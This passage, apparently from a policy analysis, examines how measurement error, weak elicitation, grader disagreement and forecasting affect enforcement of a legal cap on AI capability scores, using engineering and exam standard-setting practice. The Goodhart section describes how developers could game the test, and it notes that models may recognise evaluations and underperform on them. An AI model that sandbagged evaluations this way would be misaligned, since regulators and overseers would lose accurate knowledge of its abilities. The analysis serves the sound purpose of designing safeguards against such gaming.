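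The 5% also implies a judgement about how much worse a wrongful clearance is than a wrongful ban. If the regulator knows nothing about a model except its score, a model that scores 146.7 has a 5% chance of being over the limit. Banning it is worthwhile only if a wrongful clearance is at least 19 times as bad as a wrongful ban, since 5% × 19 equals 95% × 1. Setting the action level at 150 implies that the two mistakes are equally bad. Any action level implies some such ratio, though lawmakers may not want to state it.

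### Guard bands in engineering

Inspectors of scales, engine parts and waste water have long had to decide whether something is within a legal limit using imperfect instruments. The standard international guide is *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), published by OIML, the intergovernmental organisation that coordinates rules for legal measurements. It tells inspectors to state in advance how they will treat measurement error, and calls this a decision rule.

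Under the simplest rule, the inspector accepts any product that measures within the limit. Buyer and seller share the risk of a mistake, and the chance of one is as high as 50% for a product right at the limit. People therefore usually require a precise instrument before they use this rule. The invented test might not be precise enough, although it is more precise than some real ones. Its 95% interval covers about six months of progress, while the interval for METR's estimate of Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon covers about eleven months.

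A second rule puts the guard band inside the limit, as in the 146.7 example. One common industrial standard makes the band two standard errors wide, which limits the chance of accepting a bad product to 2.3%. For the cap, that would mean acting at 146, which would happen 97 days earlier than acting at the limit itself.

Police do the opposite with speed limits, because a driver may contest the ticket in court. OIML gives the example of a radar with a standard error of 2% on a road with a limit of 100 km/h. To be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding, the police should issue tickets only at 107 km/h or above. A regulator that wanted equally strong proof before banning a model would act only at 156.2 or above, and would regularly clear models five months of progress above the cap. Criminal law has good reasons to protect the accused, but a company that wants to sell a possibly dangerous product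 is more like a drug maker.

The engineers' method depends on conditions that AI tests don't meet. The guide assumes that the product has one measurable quantity with essentially one true value, and that inspectors have already corrected every systematic error they know of. It describes a laboratory that screens animals for a banned steroid and sets its guard band by adding a known amount of the steroid to ten clean samples and measuring the spread of the results. Nobody can prepare a model with a true score of exactly 150, so a regulator can't check its test this way.

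A cap would also make mistakes more common than the test's measurement error alone suggests, because companies would aim for the most capable model the law allows. According to the guide, inspectors have few chances to go wrong when a factory's products are rarely near the limit. If the true scores of submitted models were spread evenly between 130 and 170, regulators enforcing a cap of 150 would misjudge about 4% of them. If all the true scores lay between 148 and 152, regulators using the same test would misjudge 32%.

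### Pass marks in professional examinations

Examiners also have no way of knowing beforehand where the line should be. *Standard Setting 101* (Kane and Kane, 2018) describes how American bar examiners choose the score that admits someone to the legal profession. It says pass marks "are set rather than 'found'", so they can be judged only by whether they achieve their purpose without unacceptable drawbacks, not by whether they are accurate. A pass mark that is too low leaves clients with incompetent lawyers, while one that is too high stops competent people from practising and makes legal help more expensive.

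A panel of experienced lawyers pictures a candidate who is only just competent and estimates how many questions that candidate would answer correctly. The examiners then check whether the panel's members agree and whether another panel would give a similar answer. A panel for an AI cap would have to picture a model that is only just too dangerous. Security experts have less experience to draw on than lawyers, who have met many barely competent colleagues. They have seen few models that are barely too dangerous, and may disagree about which ones those were.

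Kane and Kane compare choosing a cutoff with setting the dose of a drug. If the effect rises sharply within a narrow range of doses, doctors can tell roughly where the standard dose should be. If it rises gradually, the data give little reason to prefer one dose to those near it. Examinations are usually more like the gradual case. If danger rises slowly with the index used for a cap, clearing a model at 151 does little harm, but there is also little reason to draw the line at 150 rather than 145 or 155. If danger jumps at 150, the exact line matters, and so does every mistake near it. Nobody has measured how danger changes with any of the proposed indexes.

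Experts only estimate the line, so it has its own error. *How to Set Standards*, a short guide for examiners, tells them to combine this error with the test's error before adding a margin. If repeated panels would place the AI limit with a standard error of 1.5 points, combining that with the test's 2-point error gives √(2² + 1.5²), or 2.5 points. The action level falls from 146.7 to 145.9, and the guard band now takes up 100 days.

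Medical schools also adjust pass marks for error, often by one, two or three standard errors. Tavakol and O'Brien (2022), in *Psychometrics for physicians*, explain that lowering the mark gives candidates the benefit of the doubt, but they advise against it when the error is large, because that suggests the test itself is faulty. AI regulators should heed this warning, because a guard band of 20 points on a very noisy test would keep the risk of wrongful clearance low but ban most models for reasons that have little to do with their ability.

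Further testing is a better answer for borderline cases. *Making students' marks fair* suggests replacing the single pass mark with a range and retesting students whose marks fall within it. An AI regulator could clear models that score below 146.7, ban those above 153.3, and retest the rest. To avoid recreating the five-attempt problem, it would have to set the number of tests beforehand and average all the results, including the first.

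Examiners know this problem well. *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components* estimates that about 60 to 65% of students who failed individual medical tests would have passed an equivalent repeat. *Resitting a high-stakes postgraduate medical examination on multiple occasions* (McManus and Ludka, 2012) uses data from a British examination for hospital doctors, which some candidates had taken more than twenty times. Candidates did improve, on average up to about the tenth attempt at the first part, but every attempt also gave them another chance to pass by luck. McManus and Ludka therefore consider a pass mark that rises with each attempt the only rational solution.

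A frozen AI model can't study between tests, so its second result can differ from its first only because of luck or changed conditions. If the law required five attempts and counted one success as a pass, the regulator would have to lower the action level to 145.4 to keep the overall risk at 5%. That would mean losing 113 days, compared with 36 if the same five tests were averaged, so probably only a developer with a forbidden model would prefer separate attempts.

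### Weak elicitation

Averaging cancels only errors that vary from test to test. Suppose poor instructions from the testers lower every score by 3 points. A model whose true score is 152 then averages 149. If the regulator acts at 150, it will clear this model 69% of the time after one test. Averaging a hundred tests reduces the standard error to 0.2 points, and the regulator will then clear the model almost every time. Because the standard error is so small, the regulator might even shrink the guard band to 0.3 points, and would still clear the model.

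Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out a model's best performance. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that careful prompts and outside tools can improve a model after training. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), METR found that on some tasks that require a model to act over many steps, differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between model versions. A cap could therefore ban an older model and allow a stronger one if testers did a better job of eliciting the older model's abilities.

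Elicitation includes how much computing a tester allows, and recent work suggests that common limits are too low. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports tests of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. With up to 50 million tokens per attempt, the time horizon of the best models doubled every 40 to 50 days, compared with 67 to 91 days under the usual approach. Newer models gained more from the larger budgets, so a small fixed budget would most underrate the newer models, which are the ones a cap is meant to limit.

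*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that a limited compute budget gives nearly the full score on some benchmarks but only a lower bound on others. It recommends plotting the score against the budget. If the curve is still rising when the testers run out of money, they shouldn't report the last score as the model's full ability.

AISI suggests that testers can save money by finding the budget at which the average cost of a successful attempt is lowest. That cost first falls as the budget grows, because tiny budgets produce hardly any successes, and later rises as more is spent on attempts that won't succeed. This is a sensible way to run ordinary evaluations, but an attacker with one valuable target may be willing to pay ten times the most efficient price. The budget for an evaluation used to set a cap should therefore depend on what a plausible attacker could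 spend, even if that is a lot. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes AISI as saying that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive."

Company policies don't yet settle how much elicitation is enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined one framework in which the company promises to use prompts, further training and tools to avoid underestimating its models. The reviewers gave the framework half marks on this point because the company offered no evidence that its efforts would match a real attacker's.

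### Ability added after the test

An accurate test result can also become wrong within six months, because users may find a better harness or someone may train the model further. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore argues that assessors must consider the configured system and its operating conditions. It adds that gaps between tests and real use create uncertainty but don't prove that a model has a hidden dangerous ability.

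An allowance for later gains makes the guard band much wider. Suppose tools and further training typically add 2 points during the life of an approval, and weak elicitation hides another 3. These errors push in the same direction, so the regulator has to add them in full to the 3.3 points for random error:

action level = 150 − 3.3 − 2 − 3 = 141.7

This margin holds systems back by about 200 days of progress, and most of it covers errors that a longer test would not reduce. The allowance for later gains can be smaller if approvals expire and the developer has to submit the latest system again. Expiring approvals don't work for a model whose parameters anyone can download, because nobody can recall the copies. Such a model would need an allowance for everything people might add to it for as long as they use it.

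### Disagreement among graders

Many of the abilities lawmakers care about appear in long tasks, such as a research project or an attempted break-in, where someone has to decide whether each attempt succeeded. If one grader passes 60% of a model's attempts and a stricter one passes 50%, their scores for the model differ by 4 points on Epoch's formula with a slope of 0.1. That is twice the standard error in the running example. Running more attempts won't remove the effect of a grader's strictness if the same grader marks them all.

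Raw agreement between graders can be misleading. Two graders who each pass 90% of attempts at random will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Statisticians correct for this with measures such as Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If these two graders agree on 90% of attempts, kappa is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

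In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) looked for such statistics in 55 papers related to AI agent evaluation and found none in 26 of them. He chose the papers to illustrate different failures, and five of them involved no grading, so this proportion isn't an estimate for the whole field. But the 26 include the papers behind several of the best-known agent benchmarks.

He also cites an experiment that compared automatic graders with people. Two human graders agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.835. A program that searched answers for the right words agreed with each of them at only 0.049, hardly better than chance. A single language model reached 0.567 and a panel of three only 0.432, so adding automatic graders doesn't necessarily help.

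A fixed marking program has the advantage of always giving the same verdict on the same answer. But in Caban's example, a program that checks answers about the capital of France by looking for the word "Paris" will accept "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is" every time. Consistency therefore doesn't protect a regulator from a bad marking rule or from the defective questions in some benchmarks.

Caban argues that errors in the tasks, the simulated users and the grading compound. If 70% of the valid information survives the first stage, 80% the second and 75% the third, only 42% remains. He presents this as a rule of thumb. He couldn't calculate the total for any of the five benchmark set-ups he examined, because nobody had a suitable measure of the third stage. The three percentages also measure different things, such as the share of sound tasks and the agreement between graders, so a regulator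 can't convert the 42% into index points or use it to set the width of a guard band. The argument is still a good reason to check each stage separately.

For decisions about whether a company may release a model, Caban proposes that graders reach an agreement of at least 0.80 on a statistic similar to kappa. The exact number is a convention, but he is right that regulators shouldn't lower it when graders fall short. He mentions a study in which three psychiatrists judged a language model's replies about mental health and agreed less than chance would predict, probably because they had no shared idea of a good reply. If experts disagree that much about whether a model's research is "novel" or its attack "serious", lawmakers should define those terms more clearly before trying to improve the test.

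### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Under a cap, any company with a system near the limit would want it to score low on the official test and perform well everywhere else.

A company could leave out an ability that customers can add back later, but it could also exploit chance. Suppose it trains ten versions of a model, each with a true score of 152, and privately tests them on the official questions. If the 2-point error comes from how each version happens to suit those questions, the lowest of the ten scores will average 148.9, about 3 points too low. The company can then submit the lowest-scoring version, which will get a similar score from the regulator. The regulator could remove this advantage by using new questions.

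The test's computing budget could also give companies a way around the cap. *Budget Internalization* (2026) describes experiments in which models learned hard tasks, including competition mathematics, through reinforcement learning with a fixed limit on the length of their reasoning. The models improved at that limit but then gained less from longer reasoning, and this trade-off persisted when the researchers varied the training. A company under a cap might prefer the opposite trade-off, with a model that does only moderately well at the official budget but much better with ten times as much. The experiments didn't test that case, but they give regulators a reason to measure every model at several budgets, which the paper also recommends for ordinary evaluations.

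Models may also recognise a test and perform differently on it than in ordinary use. If they do worse on the test, repeating it will not remove the error, and models that should be banned will tend to pass.

### Limits on training need forecasts

A regulator can wait for the test result before banning the use of a model that scores above 150. To ban the training of such a model, the regulator has to rely on a forecast, because the score is available only after most of the training is finished. The regulator must then add the forecast's error to the test's error.

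Suppose forecasts of the final score have a standard error of 4 points. Combined with the test's own standard error of 2 points, the total is √(4² + 2²), or about 4.5 points. Keeping the chance of wrongly permitting a run to 5% then requires refusing any run with a forecast above 142.6, about 180 days of progress below the limit. Better forecasts would shrink this margin, but even perfect ones would leave the 80 days due to the test's own error.

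Developers can forecast loss quite well, as OpenAI and Anthropic have both pointed out, but forecasting an index score requires another step because the score also depends on reinforcement learning and on the tools and computing that testers allow. In AISI's results, the time horizon doubles every 45 days under one testing budget and every 79 days under another. Over 180 days, the first rate produces 16-fold growth and the second about fivefold, so forecasters have to state which budget they assume.

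Wrongly permitting a training run is easier to detect than wrongly forbidding one. If a regulator permits a run that ends above the limit, the final test may reveal the mistake. But if it forbids a run that would have stayed below the limit, the model is never built, so nobody can show that the forecast was wrong. Over time, the regulator would learn mainly from the runs it wrongly permitted, and might become stricter than the evidence justified.

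Checking a run in stages would ease both problems. The developer could train to an agreed point, let outsiders test the unfinished model, and continue only if the updated forecast stayed below the action level. The early tests would have to include some reinforcement learning, since a model trained only to predict text may look much weaker than the finished product. Each check would delay the run, but a forecast for the next month of training should be far more accurate than one for the whole run.

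### What outside verification requires

An outsider who wants to reproduce a score first has to test the same model. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) lists what a result should specify, including the exact version of the model, its settings, the limit on answer length and the method for extracting the final answer. If the limit cuts a model off before it reaches its answer, a correct solution counts as a failure. A version compressed to save memory may behave differently from the original. Legal approval would therefore have to apply to one fixed version, and the tester should keep a digital fingerprint of its parameters to compare with the model that customers receive. If a company changed the parameters, it would need new approval, or the law would at least need a rule for which changes are too small to matter.

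Testers also need more access than customers get. They learn little about a model's skill at cyberattacks if it refuses to help with one, so they need a version without the safeguards that make it refuse. They also need to be able to train the model further, give it tools and read its reasoning, and they need enough money to run it at large budgets. The developer shouldn't be able to block the result. OpenAI had the right to block some of METR's conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol.

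The test questions have to stay secret, or developers could train their models to score higher or lower on them. Secret questions become less useful over time, because every test exposes them to the company whose model is answering. *When another assessment attempt is bad for progress* raises the same concern about students who resit an examination and see the same questions again. The regulator could run the model on its own computers, but would still have to write new questions regularly, and these might be easier or harder than the old ones.

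The pass mark for South Korea's medical licensing examination is always 60%, according to *Three controversies over item disclosure in medical licensure examinations*, so fewer candidates pass when the questions are harder. The British examination for hospital doctors avoids this by repeating about 30% of its questions from earlier sittings. McManus and Ludka explain that examiners use the repeated questions to put each new paper on the old scale. An AI regulator could adjust for difficulty more simply by testing old models on the new questions. If a model that has always scored 140 gets 137, the new questions are probably about 3 points harder, and the regulator can correct for that. Using several old models would be safer, since a single model might have an unusual weakness in the new material.

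Keeping the test questions secret makes it harder to give developers a fair appeal, because a company can't show that a question was faulty without seeing it. Independent experts could examine the questions for both sides under a duty of confidentiality, and the regulator could publish the questions once it stops using them. The appeal body should also be able to order a new test run by different people, with all valid results counting towards the average.

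There are legal reasons to allow such appeals. McManus and Ludka mention an American case about teachers in Georgia who had failed an assessment six times. The judge rejected a lifetime presumption that they were unfit, because no further training or experience could have overturned it. A developer that removes an ability from its model should likewise be able to have the model retested as a new version.

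A court is better placed to review how the regulator reached its decision than to determine a model's true ability. *Module 18 Standard setting I Traditional Methods* (2025), a training text for examiners, quotes a definition of standard setting by the researcher Gregory Cizek that borrows from due process. Under this definition, standard setting means properly following a prescribed, rational system of rules, whether or not a true dividing line exists. For a cap, judges could ask whether the regulator used the published action level, the agreed number of tests, and graders who met the required level of agreement.

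Appeals should be open to others besides developers. A developer has no reason to challenge a wrongful clearance, so if only developers could appeal, the process would correct only wrongful bans. Independent researchers who find a better way to elicit a model's abilities should be able to request a new test, and the regulator should have the power to suspend the model while it investigates.
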